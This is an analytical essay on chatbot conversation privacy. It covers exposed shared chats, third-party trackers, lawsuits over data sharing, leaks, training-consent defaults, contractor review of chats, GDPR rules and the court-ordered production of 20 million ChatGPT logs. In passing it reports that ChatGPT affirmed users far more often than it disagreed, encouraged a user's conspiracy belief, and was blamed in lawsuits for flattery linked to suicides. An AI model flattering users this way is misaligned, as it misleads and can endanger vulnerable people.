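Journalists reporting on the problem risked exposing the users further. Fast Company chose not to link to the chats or describe them in much detail, though it reported that one user had written about their sex life, post-traumatic stress and unhappiness in a foreign country. Digital Digging withheld names and archive links, but it quoted, in Arabic, a user's crude insult to Egypt's president and added that details in the chat could identify the writer. Anyone with a copy of the dataset can search for an exact quotation. A paraphrase would have made the same point at less risk to someone living under an authoritarian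 government.

Digital Digging had a better reason to publish another chat. An Italian speaker, who claimed to be a lawyer for a multinational energy company, asked how to get the lowest price from an indigenous Amazonian community that the company wanted to displace for a dam. The public has an interest in knowing about such a plan if it exists, but the lawyer and the dam may both be invented. People type fiction, coursework and tests into chatbots, and the plant in this chat would have produced 15,000 megawatts, more than Itaipu, the largest in South America.

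The Washington Post ran a much larger analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that it obtained through the Internet Archive. Gizmodo's summary of the findings, *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, reports that ChatGPT affirmed the user's view about 17,500 times, with openings such as "Yes" or "correct". That was roughly ten times as often as it answered "no" or "wrong". About 10% of the conversations dealt with the user's emotions, whereas OpenAI had put the share at under 3% of messages. Both figures could be right, because one counts conversations and the other counts messages. People who share chats may also differ from those who don't.

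Counts like these don't expose any user, but the Post also published excerpts. Gizmodo repeats two of them, and neither names the user. In one, ChatGPT encouraged a user who suspected that the film *Monsters, Inc.* was connected to a plan for global domination. Leaving out the name protects this person only partly, because the article quotes the prompt word for word and anyone with the dataset could use it to find the rest of the chat.

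The Post could fairly argue that the pages were public and that its findings mattered, because outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT use without their own collection of conversations. But a page can be public without its author knowing. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive information, including health data, but makes an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that this exception applies only if the person explicitly chose, with full knowledge of the facts, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people.

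Grok's button fails that test. OpenAI's checkbox might pass for users who read the small print, but an archived page doesn't show which users read it. European countries exempt journalism from many of the GDPR's rules, so a newspaper might not have to meet the test. The test is still a sensible guide to what users agreed to. On that basis, the Post's counts seem easy to defend, but quoting a private person's chat word for word needs a stronger reason or the person's permission.

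### Trackers on chatbot websites

Chats can also leave a provider's website without the user sharing them. Many websites load code from advertising and analytics companies, which sends data from the visitor's browser straight to those companies. In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues tested for such tracking in 20 popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Copilot.

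The researchers opened a new account on each chatbot and typed "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health question with a request that depends on location. They recorded the traffic in the Chrome browser while the page loaded and the chatbot answered. They decoded this traffic and searched it for the prompt and its keywords, the chat's web address and identifier, and the test user's name, email address and hashed email address. A hash is a code computed from the email address. The same address always produces the same code, so companies can use it to recognise a person across websites.

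Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent data to at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Gemini sent data to Google Analytics, but the researchers did not count this because Google owns both.

Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn exposed the most. They sent readable text from prompts and replies to Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" service that records what appears on visitors' screens so that a website's owner can study how people use the site. The recordings included the user's name and email address, which were also on the screen. Genspark also sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to display a map.

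Most of the other chatbots sent less. The paper reports that 15 chatbots shared a conversation's address or identifier with outside companies, though this count seems to include Gemini, which contacted only Google's own domains. An identifier lets the recipient link separate pieces of data to the same chat, but doesn't reveal what the user wrote. If the address opens a shared chat, the recipient could read the conversation.

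Separate pieces of data can together link a person to the topic of a chat. Claude put a keyword from the prompt into the page's title, which was collected by Intercom, the company that supplies Claude's customer support window. Intercom also received the user's name and email address when the page loaded, even if the user never opened the support window. It therefore had the user's name and a clue that they had asked about pregnancy. SeaArt sent a hashed email address to TikTok, and Perplexity sent one to the analytics company Singular.

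Private modes protected users much better. Seven of the chatbots had one, and the researchers found no chat content or user identity going to an outside company in any private session. The notices that accompany private chats do not mention this and mostly cover storage, training and personalisation.

All 20 privacy policies disclosed that the provider might collect and use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support, but eight named none of the outside companies that the researchers observed. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, which received the conversation. Claude and OpenRouter listed many of the companies and the types of data they receive.

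The study tested one prompt at one point in time, on websites rather than phone apps. Safari and Firefox have built-in tracking protection that Chrome lacks, so their users may expose less. Results may also differ for Europeans, because EU law requires consent for most advertising trackers. But the study may also miss some sharing, because browser traffic can't show what a provider's servers pass on later. ChatGPT, for example, sent analytics data to its own domain, and the researchers could not follow it from there. They also could not see what recipients did with the data.

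### The tracker lawsuits and OpenAI's consent defence

Users have started to sue over these trackers. On 31 March 2026 a Utah man filed a proposed class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google in federal court in San Francisco. He says he gave Perplexity financial and tax information and alleges that trackers let Meta and Google access conversations even in "Incognito" mode, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI sued over alleged data sharing with Meta and Google*. Perplexity told the Mountain View Voice that it had not been served with such a lawsuit.

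Jazlan and colleagues' results give this claim little support. They did not find Perplexity sending prompt text to outside companies, and its private mode exposed neither the content of chats nor the user's identity. But they tested the site after the man had used it, and Perplexity may have changed it in between.

OpenAI faced two similar suits in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reports that Saje Lim, a California resident, filed the first. Lim withdrew it on 13 May, according to the blog post *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*. On the same day another Californian, Amargo Couture, sued on behalf of everyone in the United States who had typed a query into ChatGPT's website. Couture alleges that code from Meta and Google sent users' conversation topics, email addresses and identifiers to those companies in real time, according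 to PPC Land. MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* reports that her queries concerned her health and finances, and that she used the same browser for her Facebook and Google accounts.

The case may depend on what data left Couture's browser. In one 2026 test, Jazlan and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent outside companies a chat identifier but no prompt text or keywords. That helps OpenAI, although the site may have behaved differently when Couture used it in 2025.

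In August 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that Couture had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that the company may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This argument doesn't show whether Meta or Google received any prompts, because a defendant can raise consent without admitting the allegations.

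The defence is weak as a description of what users understand. "Third parties" could mean a company that hosts OpenAI's servers or one that sells advertising, and many people who would accept the first would object to the second. OpenAI is also relying on users' agreement to a privacy policy that its own terms leave out of the contract. This is one-sided, though not contradictory, since people can consent to something outside a contract.

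OpenAI's decision in 2025 to withdraw the "discoverable" checkbox also counts against the argument. The company removed it because people who ticked it might not have meant to share their chats, and people who ticked nothing probably understood no more than they did.

### Leaks of stored chats

Mistakes can also expose chats. From September 2025, ChatGPT prompts appeared in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches led people to their sites. Owners normally see short phrases, but some of these entries were more than 300 characters long and seemed to come from people seeking help with relationships or business, according to Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?* OpenAI said it had fixed a fault that affected how it routed a small number of searches.

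Leaks from a provider's own storage can be far larger. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese provider DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret access keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz alerted the company.

In early 2026, 404 Media reported a bigger leak at Chat & Ask AI, an app that gives users access to several companies' models. Like the earlier leak, it required no break-in. A researcher could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the app's maker, Codeway, had misconfigured its Firebase storage.

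Christakis argues that breach-notification laws, which require companies to tell people about a leak, don't address how much sensitive data a company kept beforehand or in what form. If Codeway had deleted chats after a month, it would probably have had far fewer than 300 million messages to expose.

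## Consent to training and human review

Providers also use stored chats themselves, mainly to train new models. Anthropic was an exception until August 2025, when it changed its policy. Before then, it did not train on ordinary users' Claude chats unless they sent feedback or explicitly opted in. Christakis writes that this had become a significant selling point for people who cared about privacy.

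### Anthropic's new terms

Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans had to choose whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. The change did not affect customers on commercial terms, such as businesses and universities. New users chose when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a switch allowing training that was on by default. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training, which could begin immediately, according to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. Anthropic later moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October, after which consumer users had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude.

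The same switch determines how long Anthropic can store chats. The company keeps its earlier 30-day retention period for users who refuse training, but can keep data for five years from users who allow it. These periods apply to Anthropic's internal copies, and users who refuse can still open their old chats in the app. If a user deletes a chat, the five-year period no longer applies and the chat is kept out of future training, but deletion can't remove its influence from a model that Anthropic has already trained.

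Anthropic said the change would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, asked what had prompted the change, but the company only pointed to its announcement. Competition is an obvious further reason, since Anthropic's main rivals already trained on chats.

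*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic described it as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are partly true, because the pop-up required users to answer but had an answer preselected. Christakis also objects to the link between training and storage. Someone may be happy to help improve Claude but not want a company to keep their chats for five years, and the switch doesn't let them agree to one without the other.

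The Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms to use people's data for AI. Anthropic instead notified its users and excluded old chats from training unless users resumed them. Even so, someone who reopened a 2024 chat to ask one more question may not have realised that this could make the earlier messages available for training too.

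### Defaults at the main providers

In 2025, a Stanford team led by Jennifer King compared 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies trained on users' chats by default, according to Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*. Some kept the data indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out. In February 2026, Christakis reached a similar conclusion about five services, although DeepSeek's documents did not make its default clear.

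The table below uses the companies' documentation for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and also Notebookcheck for Gemini's retention periods. The rows for Grok and DeepSeek come from Christakis and describe the position on 23 February 2026.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default? | How to opt out | Retention after deletion | Who may read chats | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on personal accounts | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Up to 30 days, longer for legal or security reasons; no deletion of chats already de-identified | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and (unless the user opts out) training | Ads on some plans; past chats and memories can influence them |
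| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Switch off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | Staff and contractors, after Google disconnects the chat from the account | Google says it does not currently use chats to show ads |
| Claude | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Switch off "Help Improve Claude", or use an incognito chat | Up to 30 days; two years for flagged chats | Reviewers, for safety cases and (if the user allows it) training | None |
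| Grok | Yes | Change the privacy settings on X or grok.com, or use a private chat | About 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions | "Authorized personnel" | None in the chat |
| DeepSeek | Unclear; the policy permits it | The policy mentions a right to opt out but no clear way to use it | Unclear | "Authorized personnel" | None in the chat |

Gemini users lose the most by opting out of training. The "Keep Activity" setting controls both training and chat history, so users who switch it off can't return to last week's conversation. Google still keeps each new chat for 72 hours. ChatGPT users can refuse training and keep their history, an arrangement Christakis treats as the benchmark for a real choice.

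Gemini users also can't delete the copies of their chats that reviewers have read. Google keeps these copies for up to three years, even after the user deletes the original chat. It disconnects them from the user's account, which helps hide who wrote them but presumably also makes them hard to find when the user wants them deleted.

An opt-out may also cover less than users expect. X revised its terms of service in January 2026 to give itself a licence to use prompts and outputs "for any purpose", which Christakis thinks weakens the opt-out in Grok's settings. Since his survey, OpenAI has documented an exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work. During sessions in one of these programmes, Daybreak, OpenAI may train on a user's chats even if the user has switched training off, which it says helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. ChatGPT's voice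 mode and the coding tool Codex also have separate training controls, so switching off the main setting may not cover them.

### Advertising based on chats

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. It personalises the ads by default, and if memory is on, it can use past chats and saved memories to choose them. OpenAI says it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers.

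Under that promise, OpenAI can still use a conversation to choose which ads a user sees. Suppose a user discusses a divorce and then sees an ad for small flats. The letting agent never receives the chat, but if it had asked to reach people moving out of a shared home, it would learn something about anyone who clicked.

Meta went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads on its platforms from 16 December. Users could not opt out, but the change would not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health and religion, to choose ads. Such a rule is hard to apply because a conversation about something else can still reveal sensitive information. In King's example, a company could infer a heart condition from a request for heart-friendly recipes.

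According to Terms.Law, an automated assessment from June 2026, Google says it does not "currently" use Gemini chats to show ads. That wording leaves Google free to start doing so.

### How one click can override an opt-out

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, not just the rated reply.

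Suppose Dana Whitlock, the bus driver who asked ChatGPT about her blackouts, had switched training off. She asks ten more questions, then presses thumbs up on the last reply because it gives her a useful phone number. Although nothing about the icon suggests it, she has now released the earlier messages for training too, including the first, which contains her name, her job and her brother's epilepsy.

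Grok has the same rule, and Christakis found that xAI explains it on a help page but not beside the opt-out. Claude's feedback buttons also send the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* confirms that the company stores all of it, and the five-year retention period covers feedback.

Providers have a good reason to want the earlier messages, because a reply that looks wrong by itself may make sense in context, but they could still ask first. Christakis recommends that a click not override the account setting, or that the provider at least show an unavoidable notice first.

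### Why people read chats

Apart from abuse checks and support requests, much of the human review of conversations is labelling. A reviewer reads a conversation, rates the chatbot's reply and explains what is wrong with it. The provider uses many such judgements to train the model to produce the kind of reply that reviewers prefer. Reviewers can also check whether a new version has got worse at something, such as admitting uncertainty. Invented conversations would work for some of these tasks, but they may lack the confused, emotional or badly spelled messages that real people send.

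Providers differ in how openly they tell users about this. Google warns people not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis considers this the clearest warning among the five services and found nothing as prominent at the other four. He adds that a warning can't replace Google's duty to protect what people type. The European data protection authorities' task force on ChatGPT likewise said in 2024 that companies may not shift responsibility to users through their terms.

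Users can't tell whether anyone has read a particular chat. Christakis suggests that providers notify people, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a reviewer, or let them see a log of who had access. Notifying someone under investigation for fraud could undermine the investigation, but that objection doesn't apply when reviewers read chats to label data.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported from leaked documents and real prompts that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors could see whole conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human. One person who worked with the prompts did not think users knew that people were reading their chats.

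Contractors who review ChatGPT conversations do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live, which weakens the protection of removing their name. For example, a reviewer would learn little about a user from an anonymous question about blackouts, but could identify them from a summary that mentions a school bus and a small town.

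OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. It removes the information with a model called Privacy Filter. Constantin notes that OpenAI, on its page about the filter, warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company answered only after publication, pointing to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review chats from users who allow training, and said it removes account identifiers first.

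Later in September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. As of early December, there was no public report of a ruling on these claims or on whether the two can represent other users.

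OpenAI's statements confirm that contractors read real chats, but not how many they read or whether anyone was misled. A total in the millions is plausible. A hypothetical 500 contractors each reading 50 conversations a day would read a million in 40 working days. The plaintiffs will need OpenAI's records to prove the actual figures.

### Did users agree to it?

OpenAI will probably argue that users consented. In a separate lawsuit over trackers, it argued that a user had consented to the alleged disclosures by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026).

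OpenAI's best evidence in the Project Lily case is its help page, where it tells users that authorised staff and service providers may access their content to improve its models unless they opt out. It also says there that it may send portions of content to outside companies for "data annotation". Users who read this carefully would know that other people might read their chats and that they could opt out.

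Few users are likely to have read it. They are more likely to have seen the switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which doesn't mention reviewers. King and colleagues call this wording "guiltshaming" because it makes refusal look selfish. Most regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know about training, so they are unlikely to have known that it involves human readers.

American courts don't require proof that each user read the policy, but they ask what it would have told a reasonable person. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that consent depends on whether a reasonable user reading the disclosures would think they were agreeing to the disputed practice. A sentence about using content "to train our models" seems weak by that standard, because many people would picture a computer processing text. The help page is much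 more specific, so the dispute may depend on whether OpenAI presented that page as part of what users agreed to.

The answer could also vary between users, which would make a class action harder. If contractors read a user's chats for training even though the user had switched training off, that user would have a far stronger claim than one who had left it on. Even then, OpenAI could check whether the user had ever pressed a thumbs button.

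In October 2026 another proposed class action, filed in federal court in California, alleged that OpenAI had taken sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). OpenAI lets parents manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account, but this does little for children whose parents have not linked an account. King's team found that most of the six developers were not taking steps to keep children's chats out of training.

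### What European law requires

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A training setting that is on by default has the same defect, so a provider that relied on consent would probably lose a legal challenge. The phrase "help improve" also covers several purposes, including training, product analytics and safety research, which makes it hard to call the consent specific.

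Providers can avoid these requirements by relying on legitimate interests instead, as OpenAI does for improving its models. They must then show that they have a lawful and genuine interest, that they need the data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that companies can sometimes meet this test when they develop AI models. The test also considers what users could reasonably expect, so hiding the practice weakens the legal basis as well as the notice. Users also have a right to object, and an opt-out switch can help them use it.

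Courts have accepted this ground for some training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Private chats are a harder case because, unlike public posts, they are not written with the expectation that strangers will read them.

Health data is the biggest obstacle to relying on legitimate interests, because the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban. A large collection of chats will certainly include information about people's illnesses. Providers can answer that they filter out such details before training, but OpenAI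 admits that its filter has limits, which makes that answer less convincing.

The balance also depends on how likely a trained model is to repeat what someone typed. Christakis cites a 2026 study by Stanford and Yale researchers who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. The risk for an ordinary chat is probably much lower. Copies of the novel are all over the internet, whereas Dana's message exists once, and the researchers could prompt the model with the book's known opening. Google reported finding no personal information in the memorised text it detected when testing its Gemini 2 models. Still, no provider guarantees that a model will never repeat a user's words, and an unusual story is easier to recognise if repeated.

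Constantin argues that Project Lily breaks a different rule, the duty to tell people who will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this duty applies when a company collects the data, and that whether the data is personal is judged from the company's position, not the recipient's. OpenAI therefore can't excuse poor notice by saying its contractors don't know who wrote a prompt. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish a breach. OpenAI can say its policy and help page gave notice, and a regulator would have to decide whether they were clear enough.

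In December 2024 Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. According to Constantin, that finding accounted for €9 million of the fine. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so the decision now has little force as a precedent. Even if the fine had stood, the decision would not have settled the present question, because it concerned how OpenAI had built and launched ChatGPT, before the current notices and controls.

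### Whether default training is fair

Providers can reasonably argue that they need real conversations. OpenAI says these conversations make its models more accurate, more capable and safer, and the Project Lily documents partly support this. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame an overly flattering version of ChatGPT for users' suicides, so paying people to find and correct flattery could protect others. A sample drawn only from volunteers would also be skewed, because people with something to hide, and perhaps people in distress, would rarely volunteer.

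Safety is a much weaker reason for training on everyone's chats by default than for using flagged ones. Providers already scan for abuse whether or not a user allows training, and Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve its safety systems even after an opt-out. The main justification for the default therefore has to be the general benefits of a better model. Both the public and the provider gain from those benefits, but the users who supplied the chats bear most of the privacy risk.

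OpenAI and Anthropic apply a different default to business customers, whose chats they exclude from training, although an engineer's questions at work would presumably improve a model at least as much as questions the engineer asks at home. Companies have trade secrets to protect and lawyers to negotiate for them. A private user with a medical question needs confidentiality just as much but has no bargaining power.

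King's team recommends that providers train only on the chats of users who opt in, and filter out personal information by default. Providers would lose some data this way, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. Anthropic could have found out in 2025 by leaving both answers unselected in the pop-up that asked users whether it could train on their chats.

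## The New York Times lawsuit and OpenAI's stored conversations

Opting out of training does not exempt a user's chats from court orders. Between May 2025 and March 2026, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI first to keep chats that users had deleted, and then to give more than 100 million stored conversations to publishers suing it for copyright infringement. The users were not parties to the case.

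### Why publishers want strangers' chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. The Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis have similar cases, and the publishers file jointly as the "News Plaintiffs". They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT gives the articles back to users. ChatGPT may reproduce text that the model memorised in training, which the publishers call regurgitation, or it may fetch an article from the web while answering and repeat or summarise it.

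OpenAI's training data can show what the company copied, but finding out what users received requires their chats. The Times attached examples of recited text to its complaint. OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug", and the examples can't establish how often it happens.

The chats also matter to OpenAI's main defence, fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. If people ask ChatGPT about the news instead of reading a newspaper, the publishers can argue that it harms their market even when its answers don't copy their sentences. OpenAI can cite chats about code or homework to argue that its product does something different from a newspaper.

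### The order to keep deleted chats

The publishers first complained about deleted chats in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that users' wishes and privacy laws around the world were obstacles. By May it still had not told her whether it would keep any of these chats without an order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting there were many. Wang then issued the order of 13 May, which may have covered Marcel Bucher's lost chats.

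The order covered Free, Pro and Team accounts as well as Plus subscribers like Bucher. According to OpenAI, it also covered most businesses that build products on its models. Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their chats.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. According to her order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI argued that it had kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little, and that the publishers were speculating about missing chats before analysing the existing ones. She denied the request.

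District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the preservation order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Some users may delete chats because they used ChatGPT to get round a paywall, but people also delete chats about an illness or a marriage, and the inference is no evidence of how many had each motive. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned that keeping deleted chats could discourage people from using ChatGPT for medical or financial questions. It noted that 19 states and the European Union protect a right to delete.

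A better reason for the order was that nobody can recover a chat after OpenAI has erased it, so a court that wants to find out whether deleted chats differ from the rest has to save some first. Wang ordered a test of this kind, in which OpenAI searched logs it had not yet deleted or compressed. The publishers describe the test in a later court filing, but the result is blacked out in the public version.

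When the order ended in September 2025, OpenAI still had to store the non-European chats it had already set aside. They date from April to September, presumably because chats deleted in mid-April were still within OpenAI's 30-day deletion period when the order arrived. OpenAI said in October that it would not give the stored chats to anyone "at this time". By January 2026 the publishers wanted OpenAI to retrieve and share deleted chats, as Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

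### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers also wanted chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI compresses old logs and stores them offline, where staff can see only limited metadata, such as the date. OpenAI would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentions The New York Times, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

On 20 May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million in July, then accepted 20 million as a first step and gave OpenAI a list of the conversations they had selected.

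The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024. It leaves out Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill says it also excludes temporary and deleted chats. The sample is therefore separate from the deleted chats OpenAI had to set aside in 2025.

In July 2025 the publishers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant output. In a sample of 20 million, that would be 200 to 1,200 conversations.

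The publishers had used this low estimate to argue for a bigger sample. At the same rates, 120 million conversations would contain 1,200 to 7,200 relevant ones, and 1.4 billion would contain 14,000 to 84,000. Having more relevant conversations allows a more precise estimate of how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. The margin of error is about 14% either way with 200 relevant conversations and about 6% with 1,200.

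OpenAI used the same figures to argue that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. The exact range is 99.994% to 99.999%, although OpenAI's letter of 14 November 2025 puts the lower end at 99.996%. Even so, if OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, the first range would mean 200,000 to 1.2 million relevant ones.

### Whether to search the sample first

In October 2025, after weeks of removing personal details from the sample, OpenAI proposed to search it and hand over only the relevant chats. One proposed search method was n-gram matching, which looks for strings of words that also appear in an article. The publishers accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement and asked the court for the whole sample. OpenAI replied that the two sides had agreed on which chats to sample but not on which ones it would hand over.

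OpenAI made the case for searching first in its objection of 24 November 2025. The publishers had originally requested only chats "related to" their content. The federal rules also limit discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. OpenAI cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), in which the plaintiffs wanted customers' chats with a weight-loss coach. The judge worried about exposing users' food anxieties and personal stresses, so she ordered a keyword search first and refused access to the remaining chats of about 2,500 users.

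OpenAI also accused the Times of a double standard, because the newspaper had resisted handing over 82,150 of its own chat logs, arguing that this would be disproportionate and burdensome. The comparison isn't exact, since the Times also claimed reporters' privilege, which can protect journalists' confidential material. Still, OpenAI's users had no comparable protection, and the Times was demanding more than 240 times as many of their chats.

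The publishers denied having conceded that the other chats were irrelevant. In their letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) cited OpenAI's own research to argue that 14% to 24% of ChatGPT users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes, which is what publishers sell. Applied to conversations, those percentages would make 2.8 to 4.8 million of the 20 million relevant. OpenAI answered that a question about how to poach an egg has nothing to do with the lawsuit, although the publishers had specifically mentioned recipes. Even at 24%, about three quarters of the sample would be unrelated to what they publish.

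The plaintiffs had other reasons to want the full set of chats. They said that agreeing on search terms would reveal their legal strategy. Word matching would also miss a summary that replaces an article without copying it. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that when one side controls the search tool, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. Unrelated chats can also help test fair use. The law firm Jones Walker explains that a broad range of chats could show whether ChatGPT competes with copyrighted works or substitutes for them.

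These arguments support giving the publishers some unrelated chats, but not necessarily 20 million. Copied articles are rare, so finding them requires searching the whole sample. Measuring common uses takes far fewer chats. If about 20% of chats seek information, a random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point. An independent expert could have searched all 20 million for copied text, then given the publishers the matches and 10,000 random chats. The publishers might reasonably have asked for more, to compare different newspapers or periods, but that would still have exposed far fewer people than handing over all 20 million.

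Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the full sample. The two-page order does not mention the estimate of 0.001% to 0.006% or discuss whether a search would have been enough. Wang wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why de-identification and the existing protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it, did not protect users adequately.

She also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers received a sample of 5 million records of Claude's prompts and outputs. OpenAI had called that case the "most pertinent" one during the dispute over sample size, but it now objected that Anthropic had offered its sample unfiltered, so the judge there never had to decide whether a company could be forced to hand over unfiltered records. This distinction seems fair.

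Wang refused to reconsider, but gave fuller reasons. She found that even logs unconnected to the publishers' articles could be relevant to fair use, and that the safeguards were sufficient. She also doubted OpenAI's claim that it never meant to produce all 20 million chats, asking why it had then spent time and money de-identifying them. A separate order gave the same sample to the authors bringing a class action, according to OpenAI's updated objection of 10 December 2025.

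### How the judges weighed privacy

Judge Stein affirmed the production orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under this deferential standard, Stein had to decide only whether Wang had made a clear mistake, not whether he would have made the same order himself. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

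He relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification and the protective order. He also gave weight to users' voluntary disclosure of their chats to OpenAI.

The smaller sample protects only the people left out of it, and it probably includes more people than the percentage suggests. If OpenAI held 40 billion conversations, for instance, the sample would contain one in every 2,000. With random selection, someone who had 1,000 chats during those two years would have about a 39% chance of having at least one included.

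De-identification also has limits, which OpenAI had described to the court in two sworn declarations. Its process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify someone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. It could therefore leave in the kind of details that would identify Dana Whitlock. OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006, after AOL released the search queries of 650,000 unnamed users, two New York Times reporters had identified one of them.

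The protective order is the strongest of the three safeguards. It allows only a restricted group of people to see the logs and bars them from making the logs public. The publishers said they had given OpenAI no reason in two years of litigation to fear a breach. They were mostly looking for their own articles, so software may process a typical chat without anyone reading it. The risk to most users is probably small, but giving the sample to a second group of plaintiffs increased the number of people with access.

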